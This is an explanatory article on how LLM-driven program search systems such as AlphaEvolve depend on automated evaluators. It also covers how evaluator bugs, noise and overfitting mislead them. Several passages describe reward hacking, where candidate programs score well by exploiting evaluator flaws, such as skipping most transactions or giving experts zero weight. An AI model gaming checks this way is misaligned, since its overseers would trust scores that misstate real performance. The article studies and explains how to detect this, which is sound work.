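# How AI-driven algorithm discovery depends on automated evaluators, and how evaluator errors mislead it

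## How an AI system searches for algorithms by scoring programs

In AI-driven algorithm discovery, a large language model writes many programs, called candidates, and an ordinary program, called the evaluator, runs and scores each one. The best-scoring candidates go back to the model as material for its next attempts. This repeated cycle of proposing, scoring, storing and choosing candidates is called the search loop. Researchers have used it to find larger examples of certain mathematical objects, ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications, and better rules for assigning jobs to machines in data centres. A run can go through anything from a hundred to a million candidates, and nobody reads most of them, so if the evaluator is wrong about what counts as good, the error will usually go unnoticed during the run.

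### One turn of the search loop

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents the system's loop in six lines of pseudocode. Before the loop can run, a person has to supply a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and mark the parts that the model may change. The person also writes the evaluator, a function called `evaluate` that takes a candidate program's output and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. The loop then runs by itself.

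At the start of each turn, the system chooses a parent, the earlier candidate that the model will try to improve, and a few other candidates for inspiration. A search that always chooses the top scorer as the parent tends to use its whole budget refining one early idea, so most systems choose parents at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a simple version that ranks the stored programs from highest score to lowest and gives the program at rank r a weight of 1/r^α. Every program has the same chance when α is zero, and raising α favors the higher-ranked programs until the best one is practically always chosen. With four programs and α = 1, the best program is the parent in 48% of turns and the worst in 12%.

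Many systems also keep the pool varied by splitting it into islands, separate populations that evolve side by side from the same starting program. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, does this. Every four hours, FunSearch wipes the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island.

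An archive method called MAP-Elites sorts candidates into niches and keeps the best one in each. The niches can be based on traits such as program length or code complexity, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, so a short program can survive even if a longer one outscores it. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the best candidate for each test case, which protects a program that is mediocre on average but unbeaten on at least one case.

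Next the system builds a prompt, which normally contains the parent's code, the inspirations, all their scores, and instructions about the problem. FunSearch put two earlier programs in the prompt, the worse one first, under names like `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, and ended with the header of an empty function, `priority_v2`, for the model to complete. The model then writes either a whole new program or, more often in AlphaEvolve, a set of search-and-replace edits, which the system applies to the parent.

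Then the evaluator runs the result. Its work has two parts: a validity check, which decides whether the output solves the stated problem at all, and the score proper. AlphaEvolve can do this in stages, with small and easy tests first, so that a broken candidate doesn't use up the expensive ones. (Expensive can mean on the order of 100 compute-hours for a single candidate.)

The last step is storage, and systems differ in which programs they keep. FunSearch discards any program that crashes, exceeds its time or memory limit, or produces invalid output. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three open systems and noted that ShinkaEvolve lets only correct programs take part in evolution, while OpenEvolve has no such rule and relies on the score to hold back bad programs. Discarding failures can also lose programs that would do well once repaired. In one of the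 paper's tests, on reordering database tables, a candidate hit a 600-second timeout. An automatic retry that the researchers had added produced a repaired version, which ran in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run.

The cycle never directly measures the true objective, meaning what the researcher actually wants, such as lower cost in real use. Scores determine which programs become parents and which stay in the archive, and the prompt shows the model its earlier programs with their scores. Apart from the text that many evaluators also return, the score is the only information about quality that the loop receives. GEPA passes compiler error messages to the model, ShinkaEvolve stores written feedback beside the number, and AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade qualities that are hard to code, such as simplicity. This feedback adds information, but it comes from the same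 evaluation step, so it isn't really an independent check.

The loop depends on this signal. When Novikov and colleagues stopped reusing earlier candidates and gave the model the same starting program every time, results got clearly worse on both problems they tried.

### A worked example: circles in a square

Circle packing has become the standard demonstration problem. Sharma's *OpenEvolve* gives the usual version, which is to fit exactly 26 non-overlapping circles inside a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. With five circles, one can do the arithmetic by hand.

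A candidate here is a program that outputs five circles, each with a centre (x, y) and a radius r. The validity check counts the circles and then tests two conditions:

- Inside the square: x and y both lie between r and 1 − r.
- No overlap: for every pair, the distance between the centres is at least the sum of the two radii.

If everything passes, the score is the sum of the radii.

Suppose a candidate puts four circles of radius 0.25 in the corners and a fifth of radius 0.10 in the middle. The corner circles just touch the walls and their neighbours. The middle circle fits because its centre is about 0.354 from each corner circle's centre, which is more than the 0.35 sum of their radii. The score is 4 × 0.25 + 0.10 = 1.10.

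Now the model changes one number and makes the middle radius 0.12. The radii add up to 0.37, which is more than 0.354, so the circles overlap and the check rejects the packing. Without the check, this candidate would score 1.12, a new record, and an impossible packing would be the favourite parent for the next turn. (A middle radius of 0.103 would have been a real improvement. How much rounding error a check should forgive near that limit is a harder question than it looks.)

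Going from five circles to 26 adds little checking, with 325 pairs to check instead of ten, but it makes a good packing much harder to find. Hugging Face's *OpenEvolve* (2025) describes one run. The first program arranged rings of circles around a central one and scored about 1.87. By generation 10 a hexagonal arrangement had reached 2.18, and by generation 100 a staggered grid had reached 2.32. The final program replaced fixed patterns with a numerical optimiser from a standard Python library, using the overlap and boundary rules as constraints, and scored 2.634. The developer had helped by changing the prompt partway through the run to suggest optimisation techniques. AlphaEvolve scored 2.635, and the record before AlphaEvolve was 2.634. ShinkaEvolve later beat AlphaEvolve's packing within 150 evaluations.

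### How a score can be wrong

An evaluator can make a false accept, where it passes a bad candidate or scores it too high, or a false reject, where it fails a good candidate or scores it too low. After a false reject, the search usually loses one good idea, which the model may well generate again. After a false accept, the bad candidate stays in the database and the model builds later candidates from it.

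In FunSearch, a program with an inflated score can dominate parent selection. FunSearch groups programs with identical scores and picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, a group whose false score is ten points above that of the best correctly scored group is about 22,000 times as likely to supply the parent. The island that holds the falsely scored program also survives every reset, and the reset can copy the program to other islands. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) warn in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that a single inflated score can take over parent selection and make the rest of the search close to meaningless.

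People often confuse evaluator bugs, reward hacking, overfitting and random measurement error, all of which can produce wrong or misleading scores. An invented example shows how they differ.

A company runs six jobs every night on two machines and wants them all done as early as possible. A candidate is a rule for assigning jobs to machines. The evaluator runs each candidate on a workload, which is a record of past demand. Here the workload is Monday's jobs, which take 70, 60, 50, 40, 30 and 30 minutes in order of arrival. The score is the number of minutes until the last job ends, so lower is better. The starting rule alternates between the machines, which keeps one busy for 150 minutes and the other for 130, so it scores 150. The jobs total 280 minutes, so no rule that runs every job in full can score below 140.

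The evaluator is supposed to check that the rule has assigned every job. What it does is count the assignments and compare the count with six. This is an **evaluator bug**, a mistake in the evaluator, whether or not any candidate profits from it. It may do no harm for hundreds of candidates, because they all happen to assign each job once. (Other bugs cause false rejects. A check that failed every schedule listing the second machine first would throw out good rules for no reason.)

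Then a candidate assigns one of the 30-minute jobs six times, three times on each machine. The count is six and the last job ends after 90 minutes, but five of the company's jobs never run. This is **reward hacking**, in which a candidate scores well by using a flaw in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. The term does not imply intention, and one careless edit to a loop index could produce this candidate. Cheng and colleagues saw something very similar on a real task, which was to spread the "experts" (sub-networks) of a language model over graphics processors. A candidate achieved an excellent load balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. They added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy.

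Another candidate sends the first, fourth and fifth jobs to one machine and the rest to the other. On Monday's jobs, each machine runs for 140 minutes, which is the best possible result, and the scoring code measures it correctly. On Tuesday the jobs take 60, 30, 30, 70, 50 and 40 minutes. The new rule needs 180 minutes, while the crude starting rule would have needed 140. This is **overfitting**, where a candidate does well on the workload used for scoring but worse on others.

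Finally, suppose the evaluator actually runs the jobs instead of adding up their lengths. Other traffic on the machines now shifts every timing by a few minutes, which is **random measurement error**. A rule that would average 140 minutes might run during a busy spell, take 152, and be rejected because its parent took 150 (a false reject). A rule no better than its parent might run during a quiet spell, take 144, and be accepted (a false accept). GEPA is prone to false rejects because it first compares each new candidate with its parent on a small sample. On a network simulation with noisy scores, Cheng and colleagues saw it reject 89–97% of proposals, and noise probably accounts for some of those rejections.

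A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for another, so the company needs to identify which one it has. Timing each rule ten times and taking the median removes most of the noise, but the Monday rule and the six-copies trick still score just as well. A held-out test on nights that the search never used exposes the Monday rule but not the six-copies trick, which scores 90 on Tuesday too because Tuesday's shortest job also takes 30 minutes. To catch the trick, the company has to change the check so that it compares the list of assigned jobs with the list of actual jobs. This fixes only one flaw, and the check may still have others. The company also has to rescore the stored candidates, or the trick's descendants will stay in the pool.

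### From FunSearch to coding agents

FunSearch, published in *Nature* in December 2023, started this line of systems. It evolved one short Python function at a time, and its results took on the order of a million samples from the language model. Its best-known discovery, found in only four of 140 runs, was a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line (a "cap set"), larger than any known before. Romera-Paredes and colleagues said the method worked best where the score measured how much a program had improved, and that theorem proving was out of scope because they had no such graded score for proof attempts.

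Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025. It could evolve whole files with hundreds of lines of code in any programming language, and it needed thousands of samples rather than millions. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, down from 49, and a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. AlphaEvolve has since become a Google Cloud product, and customers supply working code and their own evaluation metrics, according to the company's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*.

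DeepMind kept AlphaEvolve's code private, so others rebuilt it. OpenEvolve came out six days after the announcement. GEPA followed in July 2025 as a tool for improving prompts, though Agrawal and colleagues also tried it on code. ShinkaEvolve, designed to need far fewer evaluations, came out in September. Cheng and colleagues then ran all three on ten problems in computer-systems performance, an approach they named AI-Driven Research for Systems (ADRS). No system was consistently best, but OpenEvolve had the strongest overall results, coming top in 9 of 20 pairings of task and language model.

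In 2026, coding agents began to replace the single model call. These agents can read a whole codebase, run tests and fix their own errors before submitting anything. Ishibashi and colleagues built one such system, Vesper, and found that on circle packing, with the same token budget, generating fewer candidates and reasoning more about each gave better scores than generating many quick ones. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) also let the agent choose the parents for new candidates by searching a database of past attempts. They cite a comparison by Gupta and colleagues of 30 fixed search strategies, in which none reliably beat a simple baseline and the full OpenEvolve recipe came last.

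Much of the search machinery may be optional. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a search that runs in a single Python script, makes one model call per turn and keeps track of a current champion, with no islands or evolutionary database. It still uses an independent program to verify each packing. AgentDiscover lets the agent control nearly everything except the evaluator, a separate server that scores each submission in isolation from the agent's workspace.

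## Does discovery need an automatic evaluator?

The usual argument that discovery needs an automatic evaluator comes from the Berkeley group that named ADRS. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the typical AI approach to a problem as generating a varied set of solutions, then verifying them and keeping one that works. Generating solutions doesn't guarantee that any of them is good, so the method assumes what they call a reliable verifier, which can accurately tell whether a solution solves the problem. They chose to work on computer-systems performance because they think it supplies one. A researcher can run a new scheduler and measure its performance, whereas it is hard to verify an arbitrary AI-written program, or even the answer to a trivia question. In a follow-up paper that December, Cheng and colleagues called generated solutions "only as strong as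 their evaluators".

The view that discovery needs an evaluator has weaker and stronger forms. The weakest is that nobody should believe a discovery until a trustworthy check has confirmed it, which is hard to dispute. A stronger form adds that the check must be automatic. This seemed almost as hard to dispute until autumn 2026, when AI models found several major algorithms by reasoning and established them by proof. The strongest form adds that the check must always be right, because a long enough search will find any mistake in it, but search loops have produced good programs using evaluators with serious flaws.

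### What a faulty check does to repeated sampling

The clearest measurements of the harm a faulty evaluator does come from a very simple search, in which a model writes programs until one passes the tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran this search on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of short Python exercises. The evaluator was the limited set of unit tests that comes with each exercise. To find out which accepted programs were correct, the researchers ran them on extended versions of the collections, with many more hidden tests. They drew at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

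In one exercise, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One candidate also converted the numbers to integers. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the hidden tests, which included decimals. False accepts like this limit how accurate resampling can be. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are correct, 10% are wrong but pass, and 60% fail. Resampling filters out the 60%, but one in four of the programs that pass will still be wrong, however many attempts the model makes.

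Weaker models produced proportionally more false accepts, so their ceiling was lower. Some could not match what GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, achieved in a single attempt, however much computing they used. Extra attempts could even do harm. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-family models tested, even when computing was free. A model solves the easy exercises in its first few attempts, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

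Those models are long obsolete, but the ceiling exists whenever the false-accept rate is above zero. If anything, false accepts do more harm in algorithm discovery. HumanEval only passes or fails a program, so a false accept counts the same as a correct answer. A search loop keeps the program with the highest score, and a program that skips the work can score far above any that does it. Stroebl and colleagues also note that they would have missed the problem if they had used the original tests both to pick programs and to measure accuracy. Anyone who reports a search loop's final score without a second check would miss it for the same reason.

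### How much of the credit belongs to the search

When a system like AlphaEvolve sets a record, the evolutionary search, the language model or the evaluator could be responsible. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested how much the search matters by removing most of it. Their simplest baseline sends the same prompt to the model many times, scores all the programs and keeps the best. A slightly more complex one works in rounds and shows the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores.

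They took nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and gave each method a budget of $20 per problem. The simplest baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine, and the version with rounds matched or beat it on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so any single result might be luck. But both baselines also beat it on eight of ten problems that involved designing optimisation heuristics.

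Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found a reason why many earlier comparisons had favoured evolution over independent sampling. Researchers normally allow both methods the same number of candidates. But an evolutionary prompt includes the parent program and part of the archive, so each candidate uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. Oved and colleagues replayed 600 logged runs, covering three evolutionary methods on five tasks, and compared them with sampling at equal tokens. On 12 of the 15 pairings of method and task, evolution was ahead by at most 5%. On the other three, all involving the Heilbronn triangle problem, it was ahead by 23–28%. That problem asks for an arrangement of points in which the smallest triangle is as large as possible, and editing a good arrangement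 keeps producing better ones.

So evolution does help on some problems. Its margins over sampling are also lower bounds, because at the largest budget compared, evolution was still improving and sampling had almost stopped. One of the nine problems that Gideoni and colleagues used is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in eleven dimensions. AlphaEvolve had reached 593, with an unknown and probably much larger budget, while none of the $20 methods got past 438. This fits AlphaEvolve's own test, in which results got worse when the system stopped reusing earlier candidates.

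Both sides of each comparison used the same evaluator, so the comparisons can't show how much of the credit lost by the search belongs to the evaluator. Measuring that would require choosing programs without any score, which neither team did. The data on Cloudcast, a task about planning data transfers between clouds, offer one hint. About 38% of the independent samples returned an error and no score, so a program chosen blindly would fail more than a third of the time, and one that ran could still produce an expensive plan.

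In the simplest form of sampling, the model never sees a score or an earlier program, and the evaluator is used only to pick the best program at the end. If this nearly matches evolution, then on these tasks most of the benefit comes from selection and little from feedback. But Oved and colleagues drew 8,000 samples per task, which is too many to compare by hand. The results therefore weaken the case for elaborate search methods but leave the case for automatic scoring largely unchanged.

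Better evidence about the evaluator comes from experiments that changed it. One of the nine mathematical problems, the uncertainty inequality, asks for as low a bound as possible. The published bound was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve and every method in the comparison got it down to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem, and with it the evaluator, so that the search covered a wider class of functions. All three methods now reached 0.3482 for the same $20, a gain roughly twenty times as large. (Much of the credit there belongs to the people who found the better formulation.)

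The researchers saw the effect of noise when they searched for scaffolds, which are fixed series of model calls for answering questions from a mathematics competition. The search scored each scaffold on only about a hundred answers, so the ranking depended heavily on luck. Every automated method's winner lost more than 10% in accuracy on a fresh test, while a plain majority vote over several answers lost about 5%. When the researchers scored the winners ten times instead of three, they could no longer tell whether ShinkaEvolve's scaffold was better or worse than the one found by plain sampling. They then added a step to plain sampling that rescored the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing one. The chosen scaffold beat all those chosen without rescoring and did about as well as a ten-answer majority vote.

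The most dramatic case in Oved and colleagues' data involves scheduling 300 database transactions. One evolutionary method, AdaEvolve, seemed to beat sampling by a factor of 5.06, but its best program had scheduled only three of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator had accepted it. When the researchers re-ran the programs from both methods and counted only those that scheduled every transaction, the factor fell to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used the same exploit.

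A flawed evaluator can evidently support a useful search if someone applies a better check to the winners before programs that exploit the flaw crowd out the rest. Three of the five evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the task. But with the same faulty transaction evaluator, all 40 winners from another method, EvoX, placed every transaction. After the audit, all three methods still had valid programs slightly better than the best samples, although the researchers had to discard three runs in which programs using the exploit filled the whole top of the archive.

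### Algorithms that nobody scored

The argument that discovery doesn't need an automatic evaluator rests on a few results from autumn 2026. The first concerns two textbook problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of n integers contains three that add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard method takes about n³ steps for n points. Nobody had lowered either exponent in decades. Researchers assumed nobody could, and used that assumption to work out which other problems must be hard. The assumption was based partly just on experience. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, includes a note from two years earlier in which the writer's reasons for accepting the assumption include that many people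 had tried and failed, and that he or she believed it.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) disproved this assumption on 5 October 2026. Their paper, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, gives algorithms that solve 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in n^2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the central algorithm, which multiplies a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one when only a sparse set of entries in the product is needed. Earlier methods either computed the whole product or computed the needed entries one by one. The new algorithm follows an old recursive multiplication scheme but skips every branch that leads to no needed entry. Known reductions, most of them published to show that problems were hard, carry the speedup over to 3SUM and shortest paths. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had previously tried similar approaches with other algebraic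 identities, without success.

The authors, both specialists, checked this result by working through the algorithm, which they simplified and strengthened, and they take full responsibility for the paper. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language.

This algorithm is one of the main algorithmic discoveries of the year, but a search loop that timed its candidates would have rejected it on any input that fits in a computer, even if the timing was accurate. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the constant factors hidden in their bounds as enormous. Even without those factors, the new 3SUM method would become twice as fast as the old one only on a list whose length is about 2^1250, a number with 377 digits.

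Matrix multiplication is an even clearer case. The number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as a power of n, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the best known upper bound on the exponent to about 2.371. Maier (2026) describes what happened next in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. On 2 October, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, over the complex numbers. Within weeks, Rafael Pass had proved the bound independently, and Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam had extended it to every field (any number system with the usual arithmetic). On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

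Neither half of this result gave an evaluator anything to run. OpenAI's October argument was non-constructive, meaning it showed that fast methods exist without writing one down. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) supplied an explicit method on 30 October. The November half is a statement about all possible algorithms, including those nobody has written, so no number of test runs could establish it. By contrast, AlphaEvolve's way of multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications is a finite object that a program can check exactly, which is why a search loop could find it. But applying it recursively to large matrices lowers the exponent only to about 2.79.

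OpenAI checked the exact exponent in Lean as well. It also packaged the theorem for a tool called Comparator, which confirms that a formal proof establishes exactly the given statement and uses only Lean's standard axioms. Maier notes that the formal version leaves out division, which the written theorem allows. The difference is small because Strassen showed in 1973 that one can remove divisions over infinite fields without changing the exponent.

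At the end of October, both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm for deciding whether a set of three-variable logical constraints has a solution. Its running time grows more slowly than the hypothesis allows. An internal Claude model found the algorithm, and Anthropic formalized the result in Lean. The site that hosts the paper lists the extent of human understanding as "some parts".

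These results show that finding an algorithm doesn't require a program that scores candidates. They still relied on a trustworthy check, namely a proof. Part of the checking was also still automated, because Lean automatically tests whether a proof is valid, without scoring it. In these cases that test was needed once per result instead of once per candidate. Lean can also be used inside a search. Theorem proving was out of scope for FunSearch in 2023, but by 2026, as Gideoni and colleagues report, Tsoukalas and colleagues had found that a very simple search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems.

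### What the substitutes cost

Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as oracles, meaning checks that never accept a wrong answer. That holds for the formal statement, but someone has to make sure that the formal statement is the one people care about. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's formal proof about the Exponential Time Hypothesis covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. In Anthropic's case, AI models compared the formal proof with the printed one, with no mechanical check of the match. Still, reading one formal statement is far less work than checking a long proof, and proofs without formal checking have a worse record. According to Maier, OpenAI withdrew three unformalized manuscripts in algebraic geometry in October after a sign error was found.

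Formal checking also takes time. According to figures quoted on the software developer Willison's weblog, OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to reach their resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Formalizing and verifying it in Lean took another 17 hours. That is reasonable for one important theorem, but a search loop could not spend that long on each of several thousand candidates.

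A language model acting as judge is much quicker, since it can grade a program with a single call. But Stroebl and colleagues class such judges with unit tests, as checks that sometimes pass wrong answers. The ceiling on accuracy therefore applies to them too, and generating more candidates does not raise it. A judge also can't measure a program's performance by reading the code. It can predict that one scheduler is cheaper than another, but someone has to run both to find out. When the judge is a copy of the model that wrote the work, as in the review of Anthropic's formal proof, the two are also likely to miss the same errors, so its approval is weaker evidence than an independent reviewer's would be. The design by Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley reflects some of these limits. A language model can add written comments to the score, and a person can give advice between rounds, but the score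 itself comes from running the program.

Human review is slow, and how slow depends on what people are reviewing. At ten minutes per program, one person would take 33 working weeks to review 8,000 candidates. A run of 100 candidates, the limit in the Berkeley group's later tests, would take about two days. Reviewing that many is tedious but possible, and Cheng and colleagues say they readily understood the winning programs in all their case studies. Long proofs take longer to review. Pass's independent proof of the matrix bound appeared four weeks after OpenAI's, which is very fast for such work. The only organised human review of the results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis involves three academics whom OpenAI recruited, and Novaknown reported a month after the announcement that no human had yet confirmed the result.

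People make errors in both directions, too. A panel of experts asked in 2024 whether a faster 3SUM algorithm was plausible would mostly have answered no, and a search that used their opinion as its evaluator would have rejected the right idea. But human readers also notice things that no checker has been set up to look for. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that two outside mathematicians who read OpenAI's November paper noticed, as OpenAI had not, that one step on the way to 9/4 was a discovery in its own right. The step gave a bound on the size of circuits needed to decide whether all the items in a list are different, the first of its kind to grow faster than the list itself.

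### The claim that survives

Every discovery needs a check that people have good reason to trust. Whether the check has to be automatic depends on how many candidates need checking, and on whether people can prove that a candidate is good or have to measure how good it is.

Performance problems usually require measurement rather than proof. One of the programs in Cheng and colleagues' study decides when to rent cheap spare machines in the cloud, and it saved on average 7% more than the best published method. No proof could establish that figure, because it depends on prices and demand that nobody can derive from first principles, so someone has to run the program on recorded data. If a search produces hundreds or thousands of such programs, only another program can run and compare them all, so this kind of discovery does depend on an automatic evaluator.

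That evaluator can use little compute and make some mistakes during the search, as long as enough sound candidates survive them and a stronger, separate check determines which top-scoring candidate to accept. The transaction scheduler that placed only three of 300 jobs had the top score until somebody re-ran it and counted the jobs it had placed.

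## Deciding whether a performance problem can be scored reliably

Only some performance problems allow a trustworthy automatic evaluator, so it is worth checking whether a problem does before starting a search. The Berkeley group has published the most detailed advice, giving four reasons why performance problems suit AI-driven algorithm discovery and three limits on which ones do. The advice is mostly sound, but it is weak on whether the measured gain is the one people want and whether anybody has written the checks that are supposed to be easy.

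### The Berkeley group's reasons and limits

Cheng and colleagues focus on working systems that somebody wants to make faster or cheaper. They think AI search suits these problems because gains are easy to measure. A new version also usually does the same job as the old one, or a simple check can confirm that it does, such as one that makes sure a load balancer has scheduled every task. The code that changes tends to be short, so people can read it. Researchers often have simulators too, which let them evaluate each version with few resources.

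The change should be confined to one small part of the system, such as a scheduler or a cache manager. The evaluator should rank any two candidates unambiguously on both correctness and performance. Evaluation should be fast and inexpensive, because a search may need thousands of evaluations. The group estimates that if each one took many hours and cost hundreds of dollars, a search could last months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also see little point in searching when a standard solver, such as one for integer linear programming, can handle the problem directly.

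AI has already overcome the first limit in at least one case. In 2025, the group's example of a problem spread over too many components was a consensus protocol. Such a protocol lets copies of a database on different machines agree on the order of commands even when some machines fail. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) reported that a coding agent had designed and implemented a new consensus protocol in about 24 hours, for about $199. The new protocol's average response time was 12% lower than the best alternative's when half the commands were writes, and 33% lower when 5% were.

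But the agent's protocols needed a much stronger validity check than a scheduler does. Running a protocol tests only some of the orders in which messages can arrive and machines can fail, so Burgelin and colleagues gave the agent tools for proving safety in Lean. The proof covers a model of the protocol, not the running code, and it doesn't establish that requests eventually finish. The researchers also tried a general coding agent without these tools. After 20 rounds, its best protocol was only 8% faster than the existing one, and its protocols from rounds 3 to 14 could stop serving requests even though most machines were still working. Agents can now tackle problems that span many components, but evaluators for these problems are harder to build.

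### Why arbitrary query rewrites fail

The group gives rewriting database queries as an example of a problem that breaks the second limit. A query specifies which rows a user wants, and there are usually many ways to write it, some much faster than others. A rewrite is correct only if it returns the same rows as the original on every possible database.

Suppose a shop's query goes through its customers and lists each one who has placed at least one order. A candidate rewrite matches the customer table against the order table and lists every match. If each customer in the test database has ordered exactly once, the two outputs are identical. But on the real database, the rewrite lists a customer with three orders three times.

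A better test database would catch this mistake, but there are infinitely many possible databases, and no fixed set of them exposes every wrong rewrite. A cleverer checker can't fully solve the problem either, because query equivalence is undecidable in general, meaning no program can correctly tell whether two queries are equivalent for every possible pair. Many pairs are still easy to check. For example, reordering joins (the steps that match up tables) provably leaves the result unchanged.

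The solution is to restrict the candidates. In *AI-Driven Research for Databases*, Cheng, Ng and colleagues (2026) searched for a policy that decides which rules from an existing rewriting tool to apply to each query, and in what order. The rules are designed to preserve a query's meaning, and the evaluator also checked that each rewritten query returned exactly the same rows as the original. That check would be weak protection against errors in arbitrary rewrites, but it is a reasonable second check when the rules are already trusted. On the standard TPC-H benchmark, the policy cut the average query time from 47.6 seconds to 8.8.

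### Verifier's law

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) proposes a more general rule, verifier's law, which holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The law also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five parts: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, a computer can check many at once, the results track real quality with little noise, and they rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

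Both lists include quick evaluation and a clear ranking, although Wei's "few seconds" is stricter than a search needs. The Berkeley searches took between about 36 seconds and five minutes per iteration, including the time the model spent writing, and most tasks still yielded improvements. Wei's list also covers noise, which the Berkeley group discusses elsewhere but leaves out of its limits. The Berkeley list adds small, isolated code and an unchanged job, which matter when somebody is going to install the winning program in a working system, whereas Wei is mainly thinking about training models.

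Wei and the Berkeley group differ most over future workloads. Wei describes AlphaEvolve as "overfitting" to a single problem, and regards this as harmless because in scientific discovery that problem is the only one anybody cares about. This holds for Wei's example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, because a packing stays correct once found. But a scheduler has to work on future jobs, which nobody has recorded yet. The Berkeley group mentions "representative workloads" when explaining how to measure a gain, but doesn't make them one of its three conditions, as it should for performance problems.

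### The ten case studies

The group's evidence comes from its own lab. In summer 2025 it ran a seminar in which students tried the search tools on their own research projects, as Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in a blog post. The students used very different settings, so for the December paper the group ran ten tasks under common rules. It ran OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve three times on every task with each of two models, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, for 100 iterations per run. Cheng and colleagues report that a search took one to eight hours, and that the upper limits on cost ranged from $15 to $30. Those figures exclude the researchers' work on prompts and evaluators, which typically took a few hours to a few days.

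For each task, the table compares the human result (the best published method or a baseline) with the three-run average of the highest-scoring of the six framework-model pairings.

| Task | What the program does | Best AI average against the human result | Pairings that beat it, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry repair | Corrects faulty traffic counters from routers | Score 16% higher | 6 |
| Cloudcast | Plans data transfers between clouds | Cost 10% higher (worse) | 0 |
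| Expert placement | Spreads a model's sub-networks over GPUs | Score 6% higher | 1 (3 tied) |
| Model placement | Assigns whole models to GPUs | Score 20% higher | 6 |
| LLM-SQL | Reorders tables so a language model can reuse earlier work | Score 5% higher | 6 |
| Transaction scheduling | Orders database transactions to avoid conflicts | Score 56% higher | 6 |
| Can't Be Late | Decides when to rent cheap spare machines | Cost 6% lower | 2 |
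| Can't Be Late, multi-region | Also decides where to rent them | Cost 14% lower | 6 |
| Multi-agent system | Organises AI agents that write software | Score 12% lower (worse) | 0 |
| Congestion control | Sets how fast computers send data | Score 67% higher | 5 (1 tied) |

Of the 60 combinations of task, framework and model, 38 beat the human result, four tied and 18 did worse. Picking the best of the six framework and model pairings overstates how well the method works, since a researcher with only one framework and one model might have chosen a weaker pairing. On Can't Be Late, only GEPA beat the published rule. The widely quoted 35% saving on that task comes from the most favourable record of when spare machines were available. The average saving was about 6%.

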